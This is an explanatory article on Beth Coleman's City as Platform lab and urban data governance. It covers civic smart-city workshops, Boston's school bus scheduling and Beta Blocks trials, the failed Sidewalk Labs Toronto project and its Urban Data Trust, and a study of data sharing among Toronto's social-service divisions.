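# Beth Coleman's City as Platform lab and her work on data governance in cities

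## What is the City as Platform lab, and how has it tried to involve residents in smart-city decisions?

Beth Coleman is a professor at the University of Toronto who studies how digital technology changes life in cities. The City as Platform lab is her research group on smart technology, urban data and civic participation. It began at the University of Waterloo and later moved with her to Toronto.

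Coleman teaches at the university's Mississauga campus and holds a graduate appointment in the university's Faculty of Information. Her fields, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *Beth Coleman*, are generative aesthetics (roughly, art made with systems such as AI) and science and technology studies, which examines how societies and technologies shape each other. She earned her doctorate at New York University and was an assistant professor of comparative media studies at MIT before she went to Waterloo. Her main books are *Hello Avatar*, on identity online, and *Reality Was Whatever Happened* (2023), which approaches AI through Octavia Butler's science fiction. She is also a practising artist, which helps explain why the lab's work so often involves play and public display.

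### Smart cities, platforms and data governance

A smart city uses sensors, networks and data analysis to run or plan its services. A sensor on a lamp post might measure air quality or count pedestrians. Software combines these readings with older records, such as complaints about illegal parking, and officials use the results to route buses or decide which pavements to repair.

In computing, a platform is a shared base on which people build their own services, as app developers do on a phone's operating system. Treating a city as a platform means treating its data, streets and networks as a similar base for residents, companies and officials, but it leaves open who sets the terms for using them.

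Data governance is the set of processes, policies, standards and measures that govern how people may lawfully and usefully collect, share and use data. For a pedestrian counter on a lamp post, it would determine who owns the counts, who may see them and how long they are kept. The Knight Foundation, an American charity that later supported the lab's best-known project, asked in *Concrete steps towards an urban Internet of Things* who would pay for the equipment, who would own the data and how the public could be sure of its privacy.

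### From Waterloo to Toronto

The lab's exact founding date is unclear, but it was running by March 2018. *Smart cities*, an undated University of Waterloo profile of Coleman, describes it as new. It was an associate lab of the Games Institute, Waterloo's centre for research on games. Coleman was then an associate professor of experimental digital media and co-directed the university's Critical Media Lab.

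Coleman was still running the City as Platform lab from the University of Waterloo around the start of 2019, when the university published *Smart Cities engage people, not just technology*. Later descriptions place the lab in Toronto. The Critical Technology Podcast introduced it as a collaboration with municipal, industry and civic groups that aimed to move smart technology towards "human-centered design".

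It is doubtful that the lab is still active in 2026. The University of Toronto Faculty of Information's page *Beth Coleman* was online in July 2026 and still listed her as the lab's director, but the text looks old. It describes her as an associate professor and the "incoming" research lead on AI policy at the Schwartz Reisman Institute, a post she already holds according to her Mississauga biography. InterAccess' *Beth Coleman*, from a 2023–2025 arts project, repeats much of the same wording, so it is hardly separate evidence. Neither the Mississauga biography nor the Knowledge Media Design Institute's *Beth Coleman* mentions the lab. Her most recent city research, from 2024, was published under the name of the Trusted Data Sharing group, of which she is a founding member. Most likely, the work continued and the lab's name fell out of use, though nobody seems to have announced its closure.

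### Apps, air quality and pollution

Coleman first planned for the lab to use data that people had already given away. In the early Waterloo profile, she argued that industry had been using big data for more than a decade and that ordinary people ought to get some value from it too. She wanted to create apps that would give residents easy access to the information on Facebook and Twitter, so that a parent, for example, could find out whether other families in the neighbourhood were desperate for after-school care. She was collaborating with computer scientists and artists in Amsterdam and Nairobi. She also thought big data could help decide where to build transit terminals and which commuter train times suited most people.

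These apps were proposals. The working examples she gave, pothole-reporting apps and maps of household carbon dioxide emissions in New York, seem to have been tools she admired rather than products of the lab. The project she had finished by then was an artwork, "Ceci N'est pas Une Tweet", which she developed in a workshop during a session of the European Parliament.

By 2019, Coleman had used augmented reality, which lays digital images over a view of the real world, to make air-quality data visible. This work was part of the Sharing Cities symposium in Barcelona in November 2018. The lab was also working with the architect Philip Beesley on buildings that respond to the people in them. The lab and the University of Toronto's Technoscience Research Unit had designed a mobile app that connects environmental pollution with health problems. The University of Waterloo listed the app among the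 lab's existing designs but gave no release date or number of users, so it is unclear whether residents used it.

The early plans also had a privacy gap. An app that tells parents which neighbours are desperate for childcare exposes those neighbours, who may have posted about it only for their friends. In the early profile, Coleman emphasised the citizen's right to the information. By 2019 she was at least naming privacy as an aim too, calling for "data responsibility that affords innovation, discovery, play as well as privacy".

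### Making a Civic Smart City

The lab's best-documented project is *Making a Civic Smart City*, a white paper and workshop guide that it released in October 2018 with the Engagement Lab at Emerson College in Boston and the Center for Smart Cities and Regions at Arizona State University. The project came out of "Right to the Smart City", a symposium at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society on March 22 and 23, 2018, supported by the Knight Foundation, according to Berkman Klein's *How do we make smart cities civic?* (2018).

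The organisers asked participants for the best ways of involving the public in decisions about digital infrastructure and tools. As Engagement Lab's *About the Project* explains, they also handed out scenarios that captured typical difficulties of smart cities, and participants had to design a smart city that could engage its public in spite of them. Out of this came five recommended actions, or "plays", as in a sports team's playbook. URENIO, a research unit on intelligent cities at the Aristotle University of Thessaloniki, has summarised them:

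- Embrace smart cities. Use the excitement about new technology to start a conversation about local problems, and let residents help define what "smart" means where they live.
- Cultivate local innovation ecosystems. Work with organisations that know the community's needs, instead of leaving everything to large national corporations, and help residents learn to read and question data.
- Invite public influence. Rethink the usual forms of consultation, with equity and community agency as the guiding values.
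- Question data. Ask governments, companies and public bodies why they collect data, how they get them and what they use them for, so as to prevent violations of privacy and civil rights.
- Design for play and civic imagination. Look past efficiency, productivity and profit, and leave room for experiment.

The people who identified these plays came from universities, governments and the private sector across North America, according to University of Waterloo's *City as Platform Lab in Waterloo News* (2018). That description does not mention residents' groups, a slight inconsistency in a project about giving residents a voice. To address this, the white paper proposed that each municipality repeat the exercise locally and test the general findings there.

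The workshop guide was meant to involve residents in smart-city decisions. A local official or community leader uses it to bring people together to discuss how smart technology affects their lives. The group turns its concerns into local plays, which are actions that reflect the community's values. It collects these in a local playbook that officials can consider when they buy technology or write policy. In a hypothetical case, residents worried about cameras at a bus stop might agree on a play under which the city counts passengers without keeping images. A purchasing officer could write that into the specification before companies bid.

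The last step is the weak point because officials can read the playbook and ignore it. Emerson Today's *Making a Civic Smart City* (2018), the launch announcement, promised only that local plays would help governments "understand and consider" public values. In the same announcement, Eric Gordon, who founded the Engagement Lab, said the approach starts with people and public value and only then turns to technology. Coleman focused more on the relations between institutions. She wanted "a better framework for collaboration and trust across sectors", with government, industry and civic groups sharing responsibility for data, and she urged municipalities to pay for data literacy across society.

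The partners planned workshops in Philadelphia, Boston, Detroit and Charlotte. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, later listed the toolkit among ten resources for city leaders. Neither fact shows that a city changed its purchasing as a result.

### The Boston school timetable

The Waterloo article about Coleman opens with a cautionary tale that introduces her argument. Its writer asks readers to imagine that their child has to start class at 7:15 a.m. because an algorithm found that this was the most efficient way to run the school buses. The writer then says that Boston's school board learned this lesson the hard way in 2017. This is the magazine's account, not Coleman's, and what happened in Boston was more complicated.

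In late 2017, the Boston School Committee approved new start times for the following school year. A team from MIT had helped produce the schedule, balancing start times against bus routes. This is difficult because each bus serves several schools, so changing one school's hours disrupts the others. Chakrabarti and Bruzek (2017), of the Boston radio station WBUR, reported that 105 of the city's 125 schools would change their hours and that some elementary schools would start as early as 7:15.

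Besides making buses cheaper, the plan aimed to give teenagers later starts, which research shows help them do better. It would have raised the share of secondary students starting after 8 a.m. from 27 percent to over 94 percent and cut the share of elementary students who get out after 4 p.m. from 33 percent to 15 percent, according to a Boston.com explainer, *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017). The district had surveyed thousands of parents and staff, whose favourite start times fell between 8:00 and 8:30.

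But families can't learn from a survey about general preferences that their own school's start time is about to change. The plan would have shifted start times by two hours or more at 17 elementary schools. Nearly 9,000 people signed a petition against it, and civil rights groups objected that parents of color, who more often have lower-wage jobs, would be least able to rearrange their days. The district's own equity analysis had found no link between the time changes and race or income. Both the groups and the analysis could be right, since the same two-hour shift is harder on a family that can't afford after-school care.

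On December 22, 2017, the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the new bell times, so no child ever started school at 7:15 under the plan. In his letter, which Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke* printed in full, he conceded "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". The district kept using MIT's routing algorithm, which had helped it cut its bus fleet by 7 percent that summer, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*.

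The case supports Coleman's general point that technical planning needs to involve residents. It gives less reason for optimism about organised consultation, because the survey came first and didn't prevent the trouble, and a protest after the vote changed the decision.

### Beta Blocks

Boston also provides the best evidence of what happens when a city includes participation from the start. The mayor's innovation office, the Engagement Lab and the design firm Supernormal ran a project called Beta Blocks, again with money from the Knight Foundation. Coleman did not run it and is not credited on it. It is relevant to her work because the Engagement Lab was her partner on the toolkit, and the Beta Blocks team set out to turn the toolkit's plays into something a city could act on.

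Boston officials admitted in the city's *Smart City Playbook* that many earlier pilots had ended with "a glossy presentation, and a collective shrug", which the city wanted to avoid. The goals in the city's *Beta Blocks* included new policies on how Boston finds and permits such experiments.

*Beta Blocks Case Study* (Gordon, Harlow and colleagues, 2020) describes three "Exploration Zones" that the team marked out in Chinatown, Codman Square and Lower Allston. Each covered about four blocks, where the city relaxed its permit rules so that companies could install devices temporarily. An advisory group of residents, business owners and community organisations guided the trial in each zone. Under the design, the group would agree on its values, examine each company's business model and data policy, and choose which devices to try and where. Once the devices were installed, it would inspect them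 on the street and review their data. At the end of the 60-day trial, it would write down the conditions under which a device would be worth having.

In Chinatown, consultation raised concerns that no vendor had thought of. When the team asked about digital bulletin boards for the pavement, the director of a business association wanted to know whether they would carry gambling advertisements, because a casino had been targeting the neighbourhood's low-wage restaurant workers. Soofa, the start-up that made the signs, filtered mainly for bad language and poor image quality, so the casino's ads would almost certainly have passed. The advisory group came to like the signs, but set conditions: bilingual labels, information that residents could use, no cost to the community, and a share of the profits or some other contribution. It was unimpressed by the pedestrian counts because local businesses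 already knew what they showed. Soofa redesigned the signs' lettering in Chinese characters.

Residents could choose only from what was on offer, though. One parking device never went up because the team couldn't get electricity from a nearby light pole. Neither the city nor the large companies on one call employed anyone who could hang a wifi beacon, and the researchers climbed ladders to install Microsoft's air-quality sensors themselves. Sensors and kiosks also do little about some of the residents' concerns. When the team analysed what Chinatown residents had said in an earlier city planning exercise, the prominent topics included affordable housing and private development.

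The recommendations went to the city's public realm director, who could pass them on to the Chief of Streets, a cabinet-level official with some say over purchases. Because the Chief of Streets already listened to the team, it had never set up a formal route through government, and Gordon and colleagues concede that the recommendations "didn't have the reception we had anticipated". The advisory groups governed the trials in their zones but had only "consultative power" over the city's purchases and data policy.

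In a later journal article, *Toward A Collaborative Smart City*, Gordon, Harlow and colleagues (2023) concluded that the model as a whole had failed to establish itself in Boston's government, but that its separate parts had succeeded as public learning and as a prototype of shared governance. Because they were assessing their own project, their admission of failure is more convincing than their claim of success. The clearest result of participation is a change to a company's product, the sign. There is no comparable change in the city's purchasing rules.

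Their main advice to other cities is to decide who will receive the recommendations, and what that person will do with them, before inviting anyone to a meeting. That would not resolve disagreements between neighbourhoods. In Boston, the Chinatown group was more comfortable with some kinds of data collection than the Codman Square group, and a city that buys one system for every neighbourhood has to overrule somebody. The team suggested designing for the most marginalised residents, arguing that this usually serves more people.

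## What was at stake in Toronto's smart-city dispute, and what did Coleman say?

In Toronto, a sister company of Google wanted to build sensors into a whole new waterfront district, a much larger project than the few devices on a few blocks that Boston's advisory groups were judging. People argued over who should make the rules for the data. Coleman spoke publicly about city data during the dispute, but there is no known statement by her for or against the project.

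### The rise and fall of Sidewalk Toronto

In October 2017, Waterfront Toronto signed an agreement with Sidewalk Labs, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, to plan a neighbourhood called Quayside on 12 acres near downtown. Waterfront Toronto is a non-profit corporation that the federal, provincial and city governments set up in 2001 to redevelop the harbour lands. Sidewalk Labs imagined buildings that could change use during the day, underground channels where robots would carry away rubbish, and sensors in walls and concrete.

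The secrecy of the process caused trouble early. *How the Law Makes Smart Cities Unaccountable* (Botero Arcila, 2025) reports that Ontario's auditor found the company and Waterfront Toronto had been in frequent contact before the call for proposals. Residents couldn't use freedom-of-information law to obtain Waterfront Toronto's documents because the law didn't cover the corporation. Local start-ups feared that a large American firm would shut them out, and many people objected to storing the data outside Canada.

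Opponents launched a campaign called #BlockSidewalk in February 2019. In April, the Canadian Civil Liberties Association sued Waterfront Toronto and all three levels of government, arguing that only elected legislators could make law on civil liberties and that nobody can meaningfully consent to sensors in a public street. In June, Sidewalk Labs published a 1,500-page master plan covering 190 acres, although Waterfront Toronto had asked for a plan for 12. Still, in a 2019 poll, about 55 percent of Torontonians supported the project and 17 percent opposed it.

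In October 2019, the company agreed to return to the original 12 acres and drop its plan for governing data. On May 7, 2020, it withdrew from the project, citing the economic uncertainty of the pandemic. Many suspected that the opposition was the real reason, and the timing fits either explanation.

### How the Urban Data Trust would have worked

Canadian law generally requires a company to get a person's consent before it collects personal information, which a company can do on a website but not through a lamp post. To address this, Sidewalk Labs proposed a new category, "urban data", which *Chapter 5 Digital Innovation* of its 2019 plan defined as information gathered in the city's physical environment, including public space and "even some private buildings". A new body, the Urban Data Trust, would decide on behalf of others who could collect and use this data. It was a data trust only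 in that loose sense, and Sidewalk Labs said outright that it was not a trust in law.

Scassa (2020), in *Designing Data Governance for Data Sharing*, and the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Sidewalk Labs’ Proposal* (2019) describe the procedure:

1. An organisation that wanted to collect urban data would file a Responsible Data Use Assessment. This would give the purpose, the type of data, the likely effect on the community, and the risks and benefits.
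2. The Trust would check the application against its guidelines. The purpose had to be beneficial, the organisation had to collect as little as possible, and it had to remove identifying details by default. It could not sell the data or use them for advertising without people's explicit consent.
3. The Trust would approve the application, refuse it or attach conditions. A successful applicant would sign an agreement and pay an administration fee.
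4. The applicant would list its sensors in a public registry, with a map.
5. The public would have access to the data by default, but the Trust could impose conditions. Anyone who wanted to use restricted data that someone else had collected would have to file an assessment too.
6. The Trust could audit the organisation, remove its sensors if it broke the rules, and take it to court.

The Trust would have started as a non-profit with a five-member board: an expert in data governance, privacy or intellectual property, and one representative each for the community, the public sector, universities and Canadian business. It was supposed to become a public agency later, which would have required legislation.

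The "urban data" category included some odd things. A garage owner would have had to apply before installing security cameras, although privacy law already applied to such cameras. So would a community group using an app to record how people used a park, which volunteers could do with pen and paper. But the Trust would not have covered "transaction data", the information people hand over when they use an app or buy a service. *Google's "Urban Data" Plan* (2019), a critique from the Centre for Free Expression, argued that the company had invented urban data to look responsive while evading regulation. That motive is hard to prove, but it was unclear what the term covered.

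### Why the privacy commissioner objected

Brian Beamish, then Ontario's privacy commissioner, sent his objections to Waterfront Toronto on September 24, 2019. He was most troubled that the city would need a non-profit's permission to put sensors on its own lamp posts in the district. Beamish called this "inappropriate" because the city has an elected council and its own legal powers, and the law sometimes requires it to collect information.

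He also saw a conflict with his own office. The Trust might approve a project, the parties would assume it was legal, and he might later find that it broke privacy law. In the first phase, no independent body would have reviewed the Trust's decisions. A company could challenge a decision against it in court, at some expense, but a resident who objected to a sensor might have had no remedy, since residents would not be parties to the contracts.

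Another of his examples is an app that Sidewalk Labs proposed for finding and paying for public and private transport. Its records could reveal a person's every trip through the area, but they would probably have counted as transaction data, which was outside the Trust's control. If one company ran transport, deliveries and other services, it could also combine their records, and residents who disliked this might have no alternative.

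The commissioner also thought existing law was inadequate. He called the aim of going beyond it "laudable" and described Ontario's privacy laws as out of date. But he wanted the province to write the new rules and give his office the power to enforce them.

### What Coleman said in 2019

In the early 2019 University of Waterloo article, Coleman called for "data responsibility" and public data literacy. She also said that joint stewardship by government, industry and civic groups was critical "if we are serious about inclusive and transparent urban infrastructure design".

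None of these remarks are about Sidewalk Labs, which the article's writer mentions once, in the introduction, as "creating a stir in Toronto". In them, Coleman calls for shared stewardship without endorsing the Urban Data Trust, and for transparency without criticizing Waterfront Toronto.

Coleman's closest known connection to the dispute was in January 2021, when she was a commentator at an online discussion of a book on Canadian smart cities. The introduction to *Book Forum on Smart Cities in Canada* (2021) mentions the failed Sidewalk proposal, but the journal printed none of the speakers' comments there. She may well have talked about the proposal, but appearing on a panel about a critical book doesn't make her a critic of the project.

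### "Smart Things, Smart Subjects"

Her views on surveillance are much clearer in an earlier book chapter, *Smart Things, Smart Subjects* (Coleman, 2018). It looks at the Internet of Things (IoT), meaning everyday objects that sense their surroundings and send out data. It does not discuss Toronto and cites no dated work later than 2015, so Coleman probably wrote most of it before the partnership existed.

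Her main example is Tile, a small plastic tag that people attach to their keys or bicycle. Within about 100 feet, the tag contacts the owner's phone directly. If the keys are further away, the phone of another Tile user who passes them picks up the signal in the background and relays the location to the owner. Everyone in the network only wants to find their own things, but together they produce a record of how Tile users move around the city. Coleman compared the tag to the ankle monitor of someone under house arrest.

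She also worried about who it would harm. In Tile's promotional video, a young woman's bike is stolen and the network tracks it down. Coleman pointed out that the tag leads to whoever has the bike now, who may not be the thief, and that this weakens the presumption of innocence.

Coleman acknowledged the benefits of urban data. Transit cards, for instance, give planners useful data on congestion. But she argued that data on how people move need a degree of transparency and privacy protection "that does not yet exist". She wrote that the question about the smart thermostat from Nest, Google's sister brand, was not whether it worked but who received the information. Sidewalk Labs later suggested putting the same thermostats in Quayside's homes.

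Coleman concluded, "There is no IoT outside of a surveillance network." As a remedy, she favoured "decorum", meaning decency in how people design and use these devices, along with open systems and citizens who understand them. She thought it "highly unlikely" that most people would take this up and doubted that legislation alone could bring it about.

The chapter suggests a criticism of the Urban Data Trust that Coleman did not make. Tile users sign up through an app, so their records would most likely have been transaction data. The Trust would then not have covered the kind of tracking that worried her most, just as it would not have covered the trips in Beamish's transport example.

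The chapter is also gloomier than her 2019 remarks. In it, she wrote that the design of connected devices is not a democratic process and that the world's biggest media companies, including Google, dominate it. About a year later, she called for industry to share in stewardship. The two positions can be reconciled, since a city may want powerful companies to join an arrangement that binds them. But she did not explain what would stop those companies from running the arrangement.

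### Who has the final say?

On paper, the Urban Data Trust was already a form of shared stewardship, with seats for government, business and the community. Suppose the city wanted to count pedestrians at a crossing, the business member wanted the counts for retailers, and the community member wanted no sensor at all. Coleman's formula includes all three but doesn't specify whose view prevails. Better data literacy would help residents argue their case without giving them a veto.

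Ann Cavoukian, a former Ontario privacy commissioner, joined the project as a consultant on the understanding that sensors would remove identifying details as soon as they collected data. She wanted this settled before anyone voted. She resigned in October 2018. In *De-identifying data at the source is the only way Sidewalk can work*, she explained that she had "no problem" with spreading control among companies and governments, but left because Sidewalk Labs would only "encourage" the other members to de-identify their data. The Intercept (2018) quoted her resignation letter, which contrasted the "Smart City of Privacy" she had imagined with a "Smart City of Surveillance".

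Coleman's "data responsibility" has no fixed rule like Cavoukian's, which is easier to enforce but doesn't cover every risk. An analyst can sometimes identify people again by combining several datasets. Data without names can still harm a group, for example if a company uses it to decide which neighbourhood gets a service.

Mariana Valverde, a University of Toronto legal scholar who co-edited the book discussed at the 2021 forum, thought the problem began with who decides what a city needs. In an interview with Sasaki, in *Being smart about smart cities*, she warned that a city without its own priorities may buy whatever a company is selling and end up dependent on it. She saw dangers "especially when cities don't own the data and don't control it", but thought the surveillance problems were similar to those of owning a smartphone. She gave Montreal as a good example because it first asked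 residents what mattered to them. They said food, and the city planned a system to find neighbourhoods without fresh produce and deliver it there.

This is close to Coleman's interest in civic participation, but Valverde was more explicit about public control. Still, she did not insist that a city department run everything. Botero Arcila notes that Valverde also defended creative uses of private law and that Waterfront Toronto had served the public well on earlier projects.

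Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa who sat on Waterfront Toronto's digital advisory panel, found three faults in the Sidewalk Labs scheme. It tried to do too much because Sidewalk Labs designed it in reaction to a string of complaints. It relied on a category, urban data, with unclear boundaries. And a single company had drawn it up from the top down, without involving the people who had a stake in the data. She preferred a "knowledge commons", in which organisations that already hold data agree to pool some of it for a common purpose and govern the pool together.

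Her analysis is the most useful test of Coleman's idea because it shows that seats on a board are not enough. The community had one of five seats, as if all residents wanted the same thing, and the company had already chosen the initial rules. But in a commons of data holders, a pedestrian counted by a sensor holds no dataset and so has little to bargain with, unless the design also gives residents a place. Beamish's answer is that elected governments should set the framework, which would at least let voters remove officials who get it wrong.

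### Lessons since the withdrawal

The problem the Trust was meant to solve remained after the Trust was dropped. Sidewalk Labs promised to follow existing privacy law, but it was never clear how the company could do so while collecting data in public space. Looking back in 2025, Botero Arcila thought a body like the Trust could have dealt with harms that privacy law overlooks, such as the use of anonymous crowd data to find out where a protest will take place. But she considered the proposed version too vague and incompatible with Canadian law.

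Coleman argues that the project failed, and perhaps had to fail, because no adequate legal framework supported it. That claim is stronger than the evidence allows, since the pandemic and strong opposition could also help explain the failure. Her argument about accountability is more convincing. Toronto's council had the final say over zoning and some other approvals, but would have used it only at the end. Until then, Waterfront Toronto took the criticism, and the mayor could support the project without having to answer for it. Coleman recommends clearer basic rules on data, along with public bodies that have the expertise and authority to run digital projects.

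Stephen Goldsmith, a former mayor of Indianapolis, was more optimistic about the technology in Governing's *Lessons From a Failed Tech Urbanist Dream* (2025). He advised cities to employ people who understand it, publish their rules, and agree with each partner on who owns the data, how long the partner may keep it, and whether the partner may sell it. He also pointed out that fewer than one in ten people read a privacy policy before clicking "agree". This is a problem for any plan that relies on data literacy, as Coleman's partly does. Even well-informed residents won't study the terms of every sensor they walk past, so the city has to negotiate for them.

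Ontario has since amended its public-sector privacy act to allow bodies outside government to manage data from several sources, removing one of the obstacles Scassa had identified. Toronto began work on its own rules for digital infrastructure during the dispute, and its council adopted them in 2022 as the Digital Infrastructure Strategic Framework.

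## What did her team find when it studied data sharing inside Toronto's city government?

Beth Coleman and her colleagues found that Toronto's city divisions had trouble sharing data even when they served the same families. The divisions' databases didn't connect, staff struggled to check which record was right, and divisions often shared data case by case because no agreement covered everyone involved. The study grew out of the City's new framework for technology and data.

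### The Digital Infrastructure Strategic Framework

On February 26, 2019, City Council told staff to develop a policy framework and governance model for the City's digital infrastructure and data. Council wanted privacy, transparency and public ownership, but it also wanted the City to share data, internally and with outsiders, as much as the law allowed. According to a staff report from the City of Toronto (2022), Council adopted five working principles in January 2020 and asked for consultation on how much control the City should keep over its core technology. That consultation led to a sixth principle. The finished Digital Infrastructure Strategic Framework (DISF) rests on these six:

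- Equity and inclusion. Everyone should be able to use the City's digital services without discrimination.
- A well-run city. Technology and data should improve services and decisions. Data governance comes under this heading.
- Society, economy and the environment. Technology should bring benefits in all three areas and avoid harm.
- Privacy and security. The City should limit the personal information it collects and protect what it has.
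- Democracy and transparency. Residents should get clear information about technology in their city and a chance to influence it.
- Digital autonomy. The City should control its own technology and avoid relying too heavily on private vendors.

The DISF covers technology that the City runs or buys, as well as new equipment in city-owned streets, parks and buildings. It doesn't apply to private property, so a shopping mall can put up cameras without following it. In this respect it is narrower than Sidewalk Labs' Urban Data Trust would have been.

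The DISF is also only guidance. Staff had first tried to hold projects directly to the principles, but this was difficult without detailed standards. Under the final version, a division that wants new technology has to explain in its business case how it considered the DISF, and the Chief Technology Officer evaluates projects one at a time. The framework has no budget of its own.

Toronto's City Council originally asked that divisions get better at sharing and combining data, and that the City collect "as little sensitive information as possible". The City's *Digital Infrastructure Strategic Framework* (2022) keeps both goals. It left researchers to work out how a caseworker is supposed to meet them both.

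### The study and its case

The City put out a call for researchers in early 2022. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The smart way to run smart cities*, Coleman recalled that her group had already worked on municipal data sharing and saw "an important and timely opportunity". The City wanted University of Toronto researchers to work out trusted ways of sharing data and to help with a common data model, a set of definitions that would give each term the same meaning in every division's database. Mitacs, a Canadian organisation that supports research partnerships, lists a project on such a model under Mark Fox, an engineering professor at the university.

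Fox also co-wrote the data sharing study with Coleman, Madison Mackley, Anderson Wong and William Lim. They published it as the university's Trusted Data Sharing group. The report dates from 2023 and appeared on SSRN, an online repository for research papers, in 2024.

For *Policy and Practice in Data Governance and Sharing*, Coleman, Mackley and colleagues interviewed staff on the Human Services Integration (HSI) project. They modelled how data moved between city divisions, and between the City and the Province of Ontario, and looked for places where the data got stuck or lost quality. They did not review how the City delivered the services, so the study can't show how long families waited for help or how many gave up.

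HSI is the City's attempt to simplify access to three income support programs, whether people apply online, by phone or in person. Ontario Works provides social assistance, the child care fee subsidy lowers the cost of daycare, and rent-geared-to-income housing ties a tenant's rent to household income. According to the City of Toronto's *About The HSI Project*, almost 18 percent of Torontonians were receiving one of these services or waiting for one.

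The project is a demanding test of data sharing because it involves five city divisions and the Province. A different division runs each program, the parks and recreation division is also a partner, and the project office belongs to a fifth, Social Development, Finance and Administration. The Province makes many of the rules and runs some of the systems.

### The five findings

The team matched each of its main findings with a recommendation:

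| Finding | Recommendation |
| --- | --- |
| City databases are poorly integrated, which makes work inefficient. | Give divisions access to each other's relevant data, within the limits of privacy and security law. |
| Staff have continuing difficulty verifying information across several sources and platforms. | Create a process for identifying the most accurate information across City systems. |
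| Service level agreements, where they exist, do too little to align the partners' data governance. | Write clear agreements that set out roles and responsibilities, including for data governance, and review them regularly. |
| Existing tools and platforms don't give staff enough insight to make good use of data. | Put more of the divisions' resources into data tools, training and staff. |
| Without a data sharing agreement between all city partners, sharing is too often ad hoc. | Develop a data governance policy that supports secure and trustworthy sharing. |

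Mackley attributed the poor integration to the way the City works. Each division decides how to handle its data within provincial privacy law, and divisions differ in their mandates, money and technology. Some use software that can't exchange data with other systems. Fox added that divisions "may even interpret privacy rules differently". If so, one division may release a file that another would withhold under the same law.

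One small example of the confusion is the abbreviation "POA" in a City of Toronto staff glossary, *HSIO Application & Support Centre*. It stands for "Promise of Address" in Ontario Works and "Place of Address" in the housing program, and the glossary includes a warning to staff that the definitions differ. Anyone who merged the two databases by matching column names would mix them up. A common data model is meant to prevent this.

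The table mentions service level agreements and data sharing agreements. A service level agreement sets out what work one party will do for another, and how fast or how well. It might commit HSI's application centre to forwarding child care applications within two days, but it does not necessarily give the centre a right to the data it needs to do so. A data sharing agreement sets out which data pass between the parties, for what purpose and under what safeguards. It might let the centre look up an applicant's income in her Ontario Works file but not read her caseworker's notes. The City of San Jose's *San Jose Data Sharing Agreement Template* (2025), for example, covers authorised uses, access controls, security, the response to a breach, audit rights, and rules on keeping and destroying data.

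The team proposes a data governance policy in response to a missing data sharing agreement, which is slightly odd because a policy sets rules for the whole City, while an agreement commits particular partners to exchanging particular data. Coleman and colleagues also call for "a more mature data sharing agreement", so they seem to want both.

### Sharing only what a process needs

Fox explained that the team's proposal begins with questions about each process, such as deciding whether someone qualifies for a subsidy: what it is for, who takes part, and what data it requires. The parties then specify what each of them will do with the data. They share only the data that the process needs, rather than pooling everything in one big database, and use the data only for the process's defined purposes.

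This requires the division that wants the data to prove that it needs them. Children's Services can show that it needs a family's current income to set a child care fee, but it would struggle to justify seeing the family's complete social assistance file. Fox also insisted on a guarantee that the data are valid, since a division that receives an incorrect income will still make a wrong decision, even under perfect safeguards.

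But the rule is strict only if the process is described narrowly. A process described as "calculating this year's child care fee" permits very little, while one described as "administering benefits" could permit almost anything.

### An illustration: one family, three incomes

Suppose a mother of two earns $2,600 a month at a café. In January, she applies for a child care subsidy and sends in her pay stubs. In April, the café cuts her hours and her pay drops to $1,200. She phones the City to apply for Ontario Works and rent-geared-to-income housing. On the housing application, she gives last year's income of $33,000, which includes a second job she no longer has.

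The family and the figures are made up, but the three systems appear in the City's glossary. The Children's Service Information System now lists her at $2,600 a month, the Social Assistance Management System at $1,200, and the Toronto Applicant Waiting List at $33,000 a year, or $2,750 a month. Each figure was correct for the period it covered.

When the April figure stays in the social assistance system, Children's Services keeps charging her as if she still earned $2,600. A caseworker there who suspects a mistake has no routine way to check. He can ask her for pay stubs she has already sent to another division, or phone a colleague who may not feel free to answer. If she reaches the top of the housing list, staff there find a third figure and have to start checking again.

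Access across divisions would let the child care caseworker see the April income. That alone might confuse him more, because he would then have three figures to choose from. The verification process would give him a way to choose, for example by replacing older figures with the latest one backed by a pay stub, once the mother has confirmed it. A clearer service level agreement would specify which division must correct the record and by when. Better tools would flag the mismatch before the mother received the wrong bill, and trained staff would know how to respond. A data governance policy, with a data sharing agreement under it, would make the exchange routine, so that it no longer depended on which employee answered the phone.

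Under the rule Fox described, Children's Services would receive her current income, its date and how it was verified, but not what she had told her Ontario Works caseworker about her health.

The three programs may not count the same things as income, though, so there may be no single correct figure. The Ontario Municipal Social Services Association (OMSSA) represents the 47 local bodies that manage these services across the province. In *Human Services Integration in Ontario* (2023), it asked the Province to work towards common eligibility requirements and verification for Ontario Works, housing and child care. Until then, the programs could share data perfectly and still correctly record three different incomes. Toronto can't solve this alone because each program has its own provincial legislation.

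### How strong is the evidence?

The study draws on one case and on interviews with the staff who worked on it. They were well placed to know what held up data sharing, but they had an interest in easier access and couldn't speak for the people whose files they wanted to open. HSI is also probably harder than most data sharing in the City because it involves personal information such as income. The City had asked for the research, and the DISF supported it. This may have encouraged the team to look for improvements within the City's existing plans, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

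OMSSA's paper describes the same mixture of separate technologies and privacy barriers across Ontario. OMSSA asks the Province for a directive that would allow municipal departments to share information, and its members had been pressing for integration for more than 15 years. The obstacles are therefore probably not specific to Toronto, though OMSSA speaks for service managers, so its paper adds more testimony from people who provide services rather than from those who use them.

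Coleman told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that "neither policy, nor engineering, nor advocacy alone" would produce the necessary framework, and that the way cities have historically delivered services makes change difficult. Fox would measure success by whether Toronto and other cities around the world adopted the team's data-sharing template.

### Could easier sharing hurt people on benefits?

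People who apply for social assistance already reveal a great deal to the government, and connected databases make it easier to check up on them. Ontario began to take over Toronto's online applications for Ontario Works on February 28, 2022, according to the City's *Implementing Centralized Intake for Social Assistance in Toronto* (2022). An automated system compares an applicant's answers with provincial, federal and other sources and assigns a level of risk. Cases with inconsistent information get a more detailed assessment.

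City staff expected most applicants to benefit. The system treats applicants' answers as accurate, and some people would receive their first payment before speaking to a caseworker. But if such a check ever used the City's child care and housing records, the mother in the example could look like a risk because the City had not updated its files.

Better sharing could also protect her, since a corrected record wouldn't raise suspicion. Whether sharing helps or harms her depends on which uses the City allows. The rule about defined purposes would stop an official from searching child care files for signs of fraud, unless the purpose included fraud detection. Officials write the purposes, and a person who needs help with the rent is in a poor position to object to them.

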